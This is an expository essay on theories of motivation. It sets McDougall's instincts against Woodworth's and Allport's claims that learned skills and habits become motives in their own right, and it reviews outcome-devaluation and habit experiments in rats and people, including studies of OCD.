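Smith's point seems fair when McDougall credits an action to a particular instinct, because McDougall did say how to recognise one. He held that members of a species seek its natural goals without an example or any previous experience of reaching them. He also treated the emotion that accompanies an impulse as its distinguishing mark, so someone acting from fear should feel afraid. And he thought people differ in how strong their instincts are. He remarked that nobody can talk a meek and humble man into wanting fame, however glowingly they describe its delights, because such a man lacks the impulse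 of self-assertion that would make fame attractive.

This remark suggests a test. If people practise the violin out of self-assertion, meek people should be less inclined to practise, and violinists in general should lose interest when nobody will ever know how well they play. If meek violinists turned out to practise alone as keenly as proud ones, McDougall could propose curiosity instead. One could test that by seeing whether they would be just as happy to spend the time on something else unfamiliar. He might then propose the instinct to construct, or a mixture of several instincts. Tests could refute each of these proposals, but they could not refute his general claim that some instinct is responsible unless he fixed the list of instincts beforehand.

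Woodworth, too, could explain away evidence against his principle. If a skill fails to motivate anyone, he could say that nothing has aroused it, that it has become too easy, or that it is still too hard. To avoid this, he would have to measure how difficult a person finds a task, and establish that something has aroused the skill, before checking whether the person wants to continue.

### Are motives forces at all?

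McDougall and Woodworth both assumed that something has to supply the force for an action, but disagreed about what it was. Dewey rejected the assumption. In the passages that McDougall quotes, Dewey wrote that in every fundamental sense it is false that a man needs a motive to make him do something. For Dewey, motive becomes relevant when we want a man to act in one way rather than another. His motive is then the part of his activity that, if stimulated enough, would lead to the result we want.

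The accountant's employer, for instance, may want to know why she traces missing pounds instead of going home, and whether a bonus or a more challenging set of books would encourage her to do more of it. He does not need to know what makes her do anything at all. Woodworth's kicking baby fits this view rather well, because if the baby was never at rest, nobody has to find the impulse that roused it.

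McDougall thought Dewey was confused. Dewey had also written that a motive is an impulse considered as part of a habit. McDougall asked how anyone could understand or direct people's motives without knowing what those impulses were. This is a reasonable complaint against Dewey, who believed in an indefinite number of inborn impulses but objected to classifying them, though it does not show that impulses are forces.

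In *Toward a scientific analysis of motivation*, J. R. Kantor extended the doubt to the whole psychology of motivation, complaining that traditional philosophical notions of cause dominated it. He asked whether psychologists need forces or powers to explain action. He thought psychological actions probably always consist of specific interactions between an organism and a particular object, and he doubted that either "putative psychic hormones" or actual physical energy could explain them.

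McDougall was vulnerable to this criticism. He described hormic activity as a manifestation of energy, apparently released from chemical stores in the tissues, but declined to say what form the energy took. A pianist gets the energy to move her fingers from her food whether she plays for applause or for the sake of playing, so measuring that energy would not tell us her motive.

Most of the dispute remains if we drop the word "force", because we can still ask what her wish to play depends on. Suppose she moves to a town where she knows nobody and rents a practice room where no one will hear, praise or pay her. If she stops playing after a month, self-assertion looks like a good explanation of why she used to play. If she is still playing there a year later, McDougall would have to name some other impulse and say what would make her stop.

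## Does Allport's "functional autonomy" answer the objection?

Suppose the pianist is still playing after a year in a town where nobody can hear her. Gordon Allport (1897–1967), a psychologist at Harvard, would not have looked for another inborn impulse to explain her playing. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then continue without them. He allowed that a motive might begin in an instinct, but thought it more likely to begin in the bodily tensions of infancy. In either case, he wrote, "Whatever bond remains, is historical, not functional."

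Allport compared adult motives to the city of Athens. The modern city is continuous with the ancient one but does not depend on it, just as a tree grows from a seed that no longer feeds it. So the reason a woman took up the piano at seven may not explain why she plays at forty.

Allport was attacking both psychoanalysis and McDougall's hormic psychology. He complained that both explain a concert artist's devotion to music by something everybody has, such as an instinct of self-assertion or a repressed sexual striving. On his reading of McDougall, a collector of bric-a-brac, a kindly old philanthropist and a mother all draw their energy from the parental instinct. The collector is an odd example, since McDougall's list included an instinct to collect. But Allport's main complaint was that people want too many different things for any short list to explain, and that psychologists could not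 agree on what the list should contain.

This variety is weak evidence against McDougall, who held that a few instincts can combine into new desires. Allport doubted that any combination could explain it, but he needed evidence that some adult motives no longer depend on the instincts they grew from.

### What he took from Woodworth

Allport called Woodworth's principle, or something like it, indispensable for explaining the variety of adult motives and their break with the desires of infancy. He disliked Woodworth's "quasi-neurological terminology" and also changed what the principle covers. Woodworth's learned drives were mainly drives to use a capacity, such as a chess player's desire to play. Allport's examples include a city-dweller's longing for his native hills, a miser's love of money, and phobias, none of which is a wish to use a skill.

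Another of his examples is a mother who did not want her child. At first she looks after the baby because she fears the law or her neighbours' criticism, or hopes for support in old age. Through caring for him she comes to love him, and she still stands by him years later, when he has become a criminal and is costing her money. Her early reasons have plainly gone. But she loves her son, which is different from loving the work of looking after him, and McDougall could say that her parental instinct had been slow to awaken.

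### Old habits and Olson's rats

Allport listed nine kinds of evidence, and much of it shows only persistence. For example, he reports that rats which will learn a habit only when hungry often go on performing it when they are full. Rats trained to take a long, difficult path keep using it for a time even after they have learned a shorter one. (Later experimenters made this sort of test more exact by making the reward itself unwanted, a method called outcome devaluation.)

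Allport's most striking animal study came from W. C. Olson's 1929 book on nervous habits in children. Olson put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, and the rats tried to clean it off. Four days later he applied it again. Allport reports that from then on these rats made significantly more cleaning movements than control animals. A month after the start they were still making a great many, although a microscope showed no remaining irritation of the ears. Allport doesn't say how many rats were tested or how many movements they made, and he notes that the experiment does not show whether the habit was permanent.

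The control animals and the microscope make this better evidence than an anecdote, and the cleaning did continue after its visible cause was gone. But the ears may still have been sensitive in a way the microscope could not show, and rats groom without being taught. McDougall, who believed in an instinct to scratch an itch, could say that Olson had made this instinct easier to trigger. Allport reports no test of whether the rats would work for the chance to scratch, so the study is not evidence of seeking.

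Allport's evidence from human fears and neuroses has a similar limit. A single accident or battle can leave someone with a lifelong phobia, whereas a dog that has learned to salivate at a bell will stop unless food sometimes follows. He also reports that a learned fear was harder to remove after a 24-hour delay, which he took to support the advice to drive again soon after a crash. Tics, stammers and phobias often survive treatment even when the patient knows how they began. W. E. Leonard, for example, traced his phobia to a childhood fright from a locomotive, but this did not cure him.

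Such cases support Allport's claim that the origin of a motive may not be what sustains it. But Leonard's phobia can be explained, like McDougall's fear of running water, as an old fear with a new trigger. And a man with a tic would probably pay to be rid of it, so his tic is unlike the pianist's wish to play.

Acquired rhythms can also outlast their causes. Rats that used to be most active around feeding times keep the same rhythm when starved, and a mollusc that burrows with the tides keeps to that schedule for several days in a laboratory without tides. This shows that an animal's body can keep time, but it is no evidence that the rhythm has become a motive.

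Allport added the case of an alcoholic who had been confined without drink for months and still had fierce cravings every three weeks. This man was certainly seeking alcohol rather than the activity of drinking. Allport thought that smokers crave the ritual of smoking as well as the drug. If they would cross town for a nicotine-free cigarette, that would be a good example of seeking the activity itself.

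### Unfinished tasks

The evidence for self-maintenance is better. A baby throws down a spoon, a parent picks it up, and the baby keeps throwing it down long after the parent has tired of the game. Allport attributed this to a "circular reflex", in which completing an act provides the stimulus for repeating it. He saw no need to trace the motive back further, since the act keeps itself going until the baby gets tired or does something else.

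Older people react similarly to unfinished tasks. Allport cites experiments by Bluma Zeigarnik, who found that people remember interrupted tasks better than completed ones, and by Maria Ovsiankina, who found that people return to an interrupted task even despite considerable opposition. In a third study, by I. Kendig, even trivial tasks that people had taken up casually became almost haunting until they finished them. Allport inferred that an unfinished task creates its own need, independent of self-assertion or rivalry.

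Ovsiankina's finding is the most useful of these because it passes McDougall's test of the obstacle. Someone who resists being kept from a task is not just responding to a cue. But she might still want to please the experimenter or avoid looking like someone who gives up. This kind of need also disappears when the task is done, so a man who is desperate to fit the last piece of a jigsaw may have no wish to buy another.

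Allport describes Louis Pasteur as so absorbed in research that he forgot food, sleep and his family. This example adds little to Woodworth's story about Gauss, since Pasteur may have been working for glory.

### The sailor, the musician and the student

Allport's best evidence of seeking comes from everyday examples. A former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living is now a wealthy banker, but he longs for the sea more than ever. A musician mastered her instrument because somebody had insulted her playing. Nobody would insult her playing now, but she longs to return to the instrument after an enforced absence. A student takes a course because it is compulsory or held at a convenient hour, and becomes absorbed in the subject for life.

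These stories are believable, but they show only that the *original* motive has gone. McDougall could accept that, because he thought a skill could serve any impulse. He could say that the sailor first went to sea from hunger and now misses the adventure, or that the musician once wanted to silence her critics and now wants admiration. To refute him, Allport would have to show that no inborn motive has replaced the first one, which is much harder than showing that the first one has ended.

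The same difficulty affects an industrial finding that Allport mentions, in which workers who sped up for a special incentive kept up the faster pace after it ended. He thought the pace had become a habit, but the workers might instead have worried about what the foreman would think if they slowed down.

Allport also points out that people tend to be interested in what they are good at. This fits his theory, but people may instead become good at what interests them because they practise it more. Following the same people over several years would help to separate the two explanations. If the musician's skill improved first and her interest grew later, Allport would have a better case.

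Allport offers less evidence of recruitment. People with strong aesthetic interests respond faster to art-related words in word-association tests and remember more items about art from a newspaper. So an established interest affects what people notice, much as Woodworth's intention to add affects which number comes to mind. This is evidence of steering, but it does not show that these people would learn something tedious for the sake of art. Allport's businessman is closer to recruitment, since he is already rich but ruins his health, and sometimes his finances, to carry out his plans, though he may be after power or status.

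Finally, Allport argued that psychologists provide evidence for functional autonomy whenever they show that a supposed instinct is learned. If curiosity or workmanship is not an instinct, he wrote, it must be an autonomous sentiment. This does not follow, because a learned sentiment might still depend on some other motive, as McDougall thought all sentiments do.

### Why perfect skills don't drive people

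In his 1920 article, McDougall asked why, if mechanisms can become drives, skills do not gain driving force as people practise them to perfection. Adults have practised walking, talking and dressing for decades, but they usually do these things for some other reason. Allport thought this objection strong enough to require a change in Woodworth's principle.

Allport answered that only "mechanisms-on-the-make" serve as drives. A small child learning to walk will walk for the sake of it. A novice driver wants to master driving, but once she has, she drives to get somewhere. Art, science and love can hold people's interest for a lifetime because nobody ever finishes with them. Allport believed that this correction met the objection.

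Woodworth had already set much the same limit in 1918, but he explained it by the enjoyment of difficulty. Allport thought an incomplete activity creates a tension that only completing it will relieve. The two would therefore disagree about tasks that are long but easy. If the accountant has stamped nine hundred of a thousand invoices, Woodworth would expect her to be bored, while Allport would expect her to feel some pull to do the last hundred.

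Allport's correction deals with walking and dressing fairly well, though he admitted in a footnote that some people do seem to like walking or talking for its own sake. It does not explain why so many people who left school with half-learned French have no desire to finish learning it. So a skill does not become a drive just because it is incomplete.

Restricting drives to unfinished skills also excludes much of Allport's own evidence. A rat on a familiar path has nothing left to perfect, and neither does a man who has had the same tic for twenty years. Allport can't count these habits as drives without giving up his answer to McDougall.

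### Could it be slow extinction?

In 1942 the psychologist David McClelland interpreted functional autonomy less generously, as the slow extinction of a learned response, which is its weakening after the reward for it stops. Extinction can take a long time, so an observer who looks too early may think the response has become independent when it is still weakening.

Extinction fits most of the animal evidence. The rats kept to the long path only "for a time", and the mollusc kept its rhythm for several days. Olson's rats were still cleaning their ears after a month, but Allport does not say whether they were doing it less often. To rule out extinction, an experimenter would have had to count the movements for much longer and find that their frequency levelled off.

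The ex-sailor is harder to explain this way, because Allport says his longing grows over the years. But a response weakens when someone performs it without reward, and the ex-sailor, now a banker, never goes to sea, so his old habit has had no chance to weaken. A better test would be to let him sail every weekend, unpaid, for ten years. If he were still keen after that, the slow extinction of a habit once rewarded by wages would be a poor explanation. He must then be getting something from sailing now, and we would still have to ask whether that is the sailing itself or something else, such as company or admiration.

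### Bertocci and taking motives at face value

The philosopher Peter Bertocci defended inborn urges in a 1940 critique and asked what keeps an autonomous motive going. Allport, who had commented on a draft, replied in the same issue. Connelly (1973) recounts in *The Role of Self-Experience in Personality Theory* that the two became friends and continued the argument until Allport died in 1967.

One of the main issues in the dispute was how a person remains the same person while growing up. If motives keep becoming independent of their origins, it is unclear what connects the child who wanted praise with the adult who wants to understand music. Inborn urges would connect them, since they would be present throughout. But this doesn't show that inborn urges motivate the adult, because memories or a continuous body might provide the connection instead.

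In the reply that Connelly quotes, Allport said it was more reasonable "to take a motive at its face value" unless someone could prove that an instinct or infantile fixation sustained it. He had distrusted explanations based on hidden motives since he was a young man. According to the encyclopedia article *Allport, Gordon Willard*, he once visited Sigmund Freud and described a small boy on a tram who was terrified of dirt. Freud asked whether the boy was Allport. Allport took this as a sign that psychoanalysts look for deep motives too eagerly.

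Allport's rule is sensible in ordinary life. If a colleague says she stayed late because she was enjoying the work, we should usually believe her. But her explanation doesn't answer Bertocci's question about what her enjoyment depends on. Allport's rule also puts the burden of proof on his opponents, just as McDougall had put it on his, and neither man could win the argument that way.

### Two kinds of autonomy

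In *Pattern and Growth in Personality* (1961), Allport divided functional autonomy into two kinds. In perseverative autonomy, the simpler kind, a mechanism started by one motive keeps itself going, at least for a time. Connelly lists Allport's examples as addiction, circular mechanisms, familiarity, routine and experiments on rats. Propriate autonomy belongs to the interests, values and sentiments that make up a person's sense of who they are. Allport called this part of the personality the proprium. Feist and Feist (2021), in *Theories of Personality*, describe it as whatever people regard as warm, central and important in their lives. Habits such as smoking and brushing one's teeth, they say, usually fall outside it.

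This division comes close to conceding that mere habits are not full motives. Allport still called habits autonomous when they kept themselves going, but he regarded propriate autonomy as much more important. Most of his animal evidence now supported only the lesser kind, which McDougall could most easily accept. Propriate autonomy would have refuted McDougall, but Allport had little evidence for it beyond everyday examples, and, as Connelly notes, he admitted that it depended on philosophical assumptions about human personality.

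Allport also listed things that are not functionally autonomous, including reflexes, bodily drives and, according to Feist and Feist, "habits in the process of being formed". This is surprising, because in 1937 he had said that only mechanisms in the process of being perfected serve as drives. Perhaps he meant that a habit still needs its original motive while it is forming, even if practising it has begun to be attractive. But then a skill could be a drive without being autonomous, and the child who toddles about for fun would no longer be an example of functional autonomy.

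Propriate functional autonomy raises a further problem for Woodworth's principle. Suppose the accountant stays late because being a careful accountant is part of who she thinks she is. Her motive may then come from her idea of herself, with her skill only serving it. This would have suited McDougall, who would probably have called that idea a sentiment and traced its force to self-assertion.

McDougall's explanation would even be compatible with Allport's 1961 definition, by which an acquired motive is autonomous if its tensions differ in kind from those it grew out of. If the accountant started work because she needed to eat and now works because she wants to be admired, her present motive seems to qualify. Yet one of McDougall's instincts would have taken over from another.

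### A name or an explanation?

Allport had great difficulty explaining how a motive becomes independent. Connelly reports that in 1961 Allport said it happens because it is the essence of people's purposive nature, and that nobody would understand it clearly without knowing more about the neurological mechanisms. The first statement explains very little and resembles McDougall's answer that creatures seek their goals because it is their nature. Allport also admitted that no simple test shows whether a motive is autonomous, and that motives may be autonomous to different degrees. Feist and Feist rate his theory low on falsifiability.

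The 1937 article offered a partial explanation. If an unfinished task creates its own tension, and some activities can never be finished, then an interest might last for decades without the motive that started it. Experimenters can test this, since it predicts that people should lose interest when they reach a definite end. But it does not explain why an unfinished activity interests one person and not another, or why someone who has finished one piece of work looks for the next.

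Allport compares an adult's interest to a tree that no longer needs its seed, but he does not explain what sustains the interest instead. A tree can do without its seed because its roots and leaves feed it, and botanists can describe how these take over as the seedling grows. The tree and modern Athens have both outlived their original source of support, but each now has another, and McDougall always claimed that an adult's interests draw on one too. To explain the accountant's interest, Allport would have had to say what changed between the year when she would have left for a better salary and the year when she would not, and why the same change never happened to the man at the next desk.

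## Does a heavily practised act continue after its reward has lost value?

Suppose the accountant inherits so much money that her salary no longer matters to her. If she soon resigns, she was working for the salary. If she keeps coming to work, something else brings her in, which might be an interest in the accounts or only habit. Psychologists have tested rats in this way since the early 1980s, and people more recently, by making a reward, usually food, lose its value.

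### How outcome devaluation works

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then returns the rat to its home cage and makes the pellets unwanted, either by letting it eat its fill of them or by pairing them with lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. The rat then goes back to the lever, and the experimenter counts its presses while delivering no pellets.

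The experimenter withholds the pellets to see what the rat does with what it already knows. If pressing produced a sickening pellet, the rat could learn on the spot to stop. Any rat will press less when pellets stop coming, so the experimenter also needs to know how much it would press for a food it still wanted.

A rat that presses a lever less once it no longer wants the pellets must know that pressing produces them and be taking their current value into account. Psychologists call its pressing goal-directed. If the rat presses as often as it would for food it wanted, they usually call the pressing a habit and infer that the lever or the cage now triggers the pressing directly.

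Continued pressing does not always show that a rat is acting from habit. The rat may never have learned what the lever produces, or it may still want the pellets. Both possibilities have complicated studies of people.

### Overtrained rats

In a classic 1982 paper, C. D. Adams, who devised the test with Anthony Dickinson, reported that rats pressed a lever less for pellets they no longer wanted if their training had been moderate, but kept pressing if it had been extensive. The usual explanation is that the brain has two systems for controlling action, one guided by the action's expected results and one that links a stimulus directly to a response, and that repetition shifts control from the first to the second.

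Other researchers have had mixed success replicating the effect in rodents. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) lists several failures. As early as 1985, Colwill and Rescorla reported that rats remained sensitive to reward devaluation after extensive training.

Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested rats after two, eight or sixteen days of training, with ten or eleven in each group. Only the rats with eight days of training pressed less after eating their fill of the reward. The sixteen-day result agrees with Adams's, but long practice cannot explain why rats were just as insensitive to the reward's loss of value after two days. Perhaps they had not yet learned that pressing the lever produced the reward.

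In the mouse experiment of *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021), devaluation reduced lever pressing after short training but not after extended training, as Adams would have predicted. But the extensively trained mice pressed less overall, which may have left them less room to cut back. The kind of reward can also matter. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), five rats that worked for sugar solution became insensitive to devaluation, while five that worked for grain pellets did not, although both groups had pressed at similar rates in training.

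Long training can therefore make a rodent's pressing insensitive to the value of its reward, but it does not do so reliably. De Wit and colleagues mention two conditions that affect this. Rats become insensitive more readily when a reward becomes available after a certain time than when they earn it by a certain number of presses. They also tend to stay goal-directed, even after extensive training, if they have had a choice of responses. The accountant's monthly salary is more like the timed reward, but she has plenty of choice about how to do her work, so we cannot clearly predict her behaviour from the rat studies.

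### Tricomi's result and the attempts to repeat it

The first apparent success with people came from Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*. Participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys to earn M&Ms or corn chips, with a different abstract picture on the screen for each food. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three. They then ate one of the foods until it was no longer pleasant. Afterwards, those trained for one day pressed less for that food, while those trained for three days kept pressing.

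De Wit and colleagues tried to produce a similar effect five times between 2011 and 2016. They used the original task with food, as well as tasks in which people avoided something unpleasant or won points.

| Study | What people worked for | People | Shorter and longer training | Did longer training reduce sensitivity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricomi and colleagues | Sweets and corn chips | 31 | 1 or 3 days | Yes |
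| de Wit and colleagues, first experiment | Avoiding electric shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | No |
| Second | Avoiding loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | No |
| Third | Coins in a game | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per picture | No |
| Fourth, in New York | Sweets and corn chips | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | No |
| Fifth, in Amsterdam | Sweets and popcorn | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | No |

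In the shock experiment, for example, a white square on the left of the screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, which participants could prevent by pressing a pedal with the left foot. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told participants that it would receive no more shocks. Responses to the warning for that wrist fell by 74 per cent on average, while responses to the other warning hardly changed. Participants with 33 practice trials were not clearly less flexible than those with two.

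The noise experiment came closest to a positive result, but people with 96 trials were, if anything, more sensitive to devaluation than people with 48, the opposite of what habit formation would predict. In New York and Amsterdam, the data were nearly four times as likely if extra training had no effect on sensitivity as if it had one.

People kept making some responses for outcomes they no longer wanted, especially in the food experiments, but de Wit and colleagues could not increase this by giving more practice. They suggested that the noise and stress of the scanner might have encouraged habits in the original study. They had also reminded their own participants at the start of each day that they need not press for food they did not want.

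The scanner now looks like a poor explanation. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, report that Gera and colleagues repeated the experiment in a scanner and still found no effect of longer training. Pool and colleagues, who ran the experiment at several sites, also found no effect. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, also failed to detect habits with a different test, in which responding prevents the reward that it used to produce.

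Three days may be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form an everyday habit, with a range from 18 to 254. There has also been one success among the failures. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) found that longer training on a mobile phone game made players less sensitive to devaluation. But the players who engaged most with the game were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had more practice and won more rewards. This is a reason not to treat habit and interest as the same thing.

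### Were they still after the reward?

Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues sorted participants by behaviour and found that most people in both training groups had not adjusted their responses after devaluation. They attributed the failures to the task producing habits within a single day, which would leave little for further training to add.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues thought that many of these people still wanted the food. Someone who is full of crisps may keep pressing to earn some for later, because she assumes the experimenter wants a high score, or because she is bored. To avoid some of these problems, the researchers replaced food with money and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. Of 107 students, 71 clearly adjusted their responses: 40 of the 52 who trained for three days and 31 of the 55 who trained for one. More practice seemed to make people more flexible.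 The 36 who adjusted least also rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant than the others did.

The same researchers reanalysed two earlier sets of food data and found that people whose liking for the devalued food had fallen less also changed their behaviour less. The correlations were modest, at 0.20 and 0.28, so poor devaluation cannot fully explain the participants' behaviour, but it does cast doubt on whether they had formed a habit in one day.

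The best evidence for the other side comes from a preprint, *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* (Johri, Kluen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers scanned the brains of 199 people, including 55 psychiatric patients, as they swiped a screen to earn coins. After one coin lost its value, people fell into two fairly distinct groups. One group swiped mainly for the coin that was still valuable, and the other swiped about equally for both. Activity during training in the posterior putamen, a region deep in the brain that earlier work had linked to habits, predicted which group each person would fall into. The prediction was right for about 63 per cent of the first 108 people, and it also did better than chance in the people whose data the researchers had held back.

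The researchers had checked that participants preferred the valuable coin when they could choose it directly, and had excluded those who did poorly, so a failure to devalue the other coin is unlikely to explain the result. But people who knew which swipe earned which coin were more likely to be goal-directed, so some of those classed as habitual may have wanted the right coin without knowing how to get it. The study also did not compare shorter with longer training, so it may have identified people who respond inflexibly from the start rather than people in whom practice had made the act independent of its reward.

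### Too little time to prepare

People may form habits in the laboratory but stop themselves from acting on them. Robert Hardwick and colleagues tested this in 2019 by taking away the time needed to stop. According to *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*, one group practised matching four symbols to four keys for about 4,000 trials over four days, while another practised for about 40. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols.

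Participants had to respond in time with the last of a series of tones, and sometimes the symbol appeared only just before that tone. When they had very little time to prepare, the people with long practice pressed the old key more often than the others. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ. Rafei and colleagues cite several replications of the basic finding that the old response appears only when people have little time to prepare.

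Hardwick's experiment is the firmest evidence that people still make a practised response when they no longer intend to. However, its participants had to learn new keys, and no reward had lost its value. Rafei and colleagues therefore gave two groups, of 29 and 28 people, the same six days of training. One group then had to switch to new responses, and the other had to stop responding for an outcome that had lost its value.

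In the group that had to switch, old responses were about 28 percentage points less common with the most time to prepare than with the least. In the devaluation group, people correctly held back on about 83 per cent of the relevant trials even with the least time. After allowing for a general tendency to hold back, the researchers found slightly fewer slips when people had more time, but the drop was much smaller than in the group that had to switch. The researchers had no lightly trained group for comparison, so they could not say how many of the early errors were due to practice.

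Du and Haith, whose work Rafei and colleagues describe, found that long practice made people respond when they should have held back, but only with associations learned outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2. People use the alphabet all their lives, and a week of training may be too short to have the same effect. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a more recent task that brings out inflexible responding after overtraining in a session of about an hour. About half the participants in one experiment and 30 per cent in another had to be excluded, and nobody has yet compared the task's results with those of other habit tasks.

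As of summer 2026, extra laboratory training had not reliably made people keep working for a reward they did not want, though it had repeatedly made them press the wrong key when hurried. The participants had already agreed to press some key at the tone, and practice affected which one, much as Woodworth's "mental set" guides someone doing sums. McDougall could say that a wish to do well supplied the impulse and the old habit misdirected it.

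### Does a habit need an impulse?

De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale. In a meeting room, their habit did not predict how much stale popcorn they ate. If they had acquired a drive to eat popcorn, one would expect it to affect their eating in the meeting room too. The cinema seems to have triggered the eating, whether or not they enjoyed it.

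A habit of this kind fits McDougall's view in one respect, but it fails most of his five marks of striving. A response that continues regardless of its result is not guided by a goal and need not stop when the creature reaches one. If practice produces only habits of this kind, it has not given Woodworth's accountant an interest in accounting.

But strict habits are awkward for McDougall too, since he thought an instinct must set them going. If an overtrained rat presses for pellets that make it sick, it is hard to say which instinct is at work. McDougall could answer that the rat is still hungry, and that hunger is driving a movement that no longer serves it. This is plausible when the experimenter has put the rat off one food by making it ill. It is less plausible when the rat has just eaten its fill, though even then it might still be hungry for a different food. If a cue could set off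 a practised act with no impulse behind it, that would show that habits don't always need an instinct to start them, but it still would not show that the rat wants to press.

Outcome devaluation cannot distinguish a habit from an act the animal enjoys. A rat that had come to like pressing levers and no longer cared about pellets would also keep pressing after devaluation, and the experimenter would record a habit. The same number of presses can therefore come from a learned drive, as Woodworth proposed, or from a habit with no motive force of its own, as McDougall held.

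### The urge to press

People can at least report whether they felt an urge. In *Enhanced avoidance habits in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, Gillan, Morein-Zamir and colleagues (2014) gave a version of the shock task to healthy volunteers and to patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), a condition in which people feel compelled to repeat acts such as washing or checking. After three trials with each warning signal, the two groups were equally good at ignoring the signal for a disconnected electrode. After another 30, the patients pressed the pedal more often than the volunteers in response to that signal, although the electrode could no longer shock them. These unnecessary presses were associated with a felt urge to respond.

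This suggests that a trained act can come with something like a push to perform it. McDougall would naturally have called the push fear, since the participants had learned to press to escape pain. But the patients expected a shock no more than the volunteers did, and skin measurements showed no greater arousal in them, so fear does not obviously explain why they pressed more.

*Mapping Compulsivity in the DSM-5 Obsessive Compulsive and Related Disorders* reports that many patients, when asked why they had pressed, gave reasons such as thinking they might still get a shock. This contradicted what they knew and had said about the likelihood of a shock. *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder* suggests that a patient may first feel an urge she cannot explain, or find herself acting, and then come to believe in a danger that would make sense of it. The new fear may give her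 a further motive to act. If so, her stated reason is poor evidence of what first moved her, which is a problem for Allport's advice to take motives at face value.

The urge might also come after the act. Someone who notices that she keeps pressing a useless pedal may conclude that she felt an urge to press it. A correlation between pressing and reported urge does not show which came first. Researchers could help establish the order by asking people about the urge before the signal appears, then checking whether their answers predict what they do.

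Researchers also disagree about whether compulsions are habits. In *Disruption in the Balance Between Goal-Directed Behavior and Habit Learning* (2011), 21 patients and 30 healthy people did a related task with rewards. De Wit and colleagues point out that the patients who failed to adjust after devaluation tended to know less about which response produced which outcome. How well they knew which response went with which stimulus made no difference, although it should have mattered if strong habits were the cause.

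*Functional Neuroimaging of Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2015), a study of 37 patients and 33 healthy volunteers, supports the same conclusion. Patients who formed excessive habits had unusually high activity in the caudate nucleus, a region that earlier studies had linked to goal-directed action. Activity there was also associated with a stronger urge. The study therefore suggested that the patients had impaired goal-directed control and might not be forming stronger habits than anyone else. De Wit and colleagues favour this view after their own attempts to create habits by practice failed. They suggest that healthy people may acquire the same tendency to press but override it easily.

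Even if compulsions are habits, the urge behind them differs from the pianist's wish to play. Patients with OCD often regard their compulsions as senseless. A woman who feels compelled to wash after touching a door handle may go out of her way to avoid door handles so that she does not have to wash. She has a strong urge to wash once something triggers it, but she does not seek chances to wash. Her urge also tends to weaken if she faces the trigger and resists, which is how the standard psychological treatment works. By contrast, Allport's musician longed for her instrument more when she was kept from it.

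### Working for the lever

Woodworth would have the evidence he needs if a rat worked to reach a lever that no longer produced anything the rat wanted. Suppose an experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for pellets, makes the pellets sickening, and confirms that the rat now refuses to eat them. She then replaces the lever with a chain that, when pulled, brings the lever back for thirty seconds, but pressing the lever yields nothing. If the rat keeps pulling the chain in order to press, it is working for the chance to perform the act. The sight of the lever cannot be prompting the rat to pull, because the lever is out of sight when the rat starts, and the rat has never earned a pellet by pulling a chain.

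The experimenter would need two comparison groups. One should have had a lever in the cage for just as long without learning to press it, in case rats will pull a chain to get anything they can move about. The other should have received pellets whenever a lever appeared, whatever the rats did. This group would show whether the lever attracts rats merely as a sign of food, since reward cues can become attractive in themselves. Woodworth's principle predicts that the rats trained to press will work hardest for the lever, and that they will want to press it when they get it, not just sniff at it.

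The closest evidence so far does not support Woodworth. Some rats approach and handle a lever whose appearance signals food, even though they need do nothing to receive it. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* (2020) reports that, after extended training, these rats responded less to the lever if they had already eaten their fill of the food. This effect was not evident after limited training, so the lever's attraction came to depend more on the food as the rats gained experience. But these rats never had to learn a skilled movement, and Woodworth did not expect fully automatic acts to be drives. A fairer test would use a task at which the rats could still improve.

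## Can something learned motivate new learning?

The pianist learned to tune a piano because she wanted to play one. If practice had produced her wish to play, then something learned was motivating new learning, which is the second half of Woodworth's principle. This is hard to establish from a musician's life because nobody can say exactly what she wanted before her first lesson. Experimenters who train an animal from the start know much more about what it has learned. They have mostly studied two kinds of learned motive, fear of a place where something painful happened and attraction to a signal that food is coming.

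### Miller's rats

In an experiment published in 1948, the American psychologist Neal Miller gave rats electric shocks in the white half of a box. They could escape by running into the black half. When Miller stopped the shocks, the rats still ran out of the white half. He then set the door between the halves to open if a rat turned a wheel. *Fear conditioning and extinction as a function of escape*, a later study of the same method, reports that the rats learned to open the door.

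The running alone could have been a habit cued by the white compartment. Turning the wheel is harder to explain as a habit, because the rats had never escaped a shock that way. They must still have been motivated to leave the white compartment. Miller proposed that the compartment now frightened them, and that relief from the fear rewarded them for turning the wheel.

Psychologists called this fear an acquired drive. According to Young and Brown, in *Drives*, O. H. Mowrer had set out the reasoning in 1939, and Miller used the term in the title of a paper two years later. The fear was acquired because the rats had learned to feel it in that compartment. Psychologists considered it a drive because it stirred the animal to action, its arrival was punishing and its removal was rewarding.

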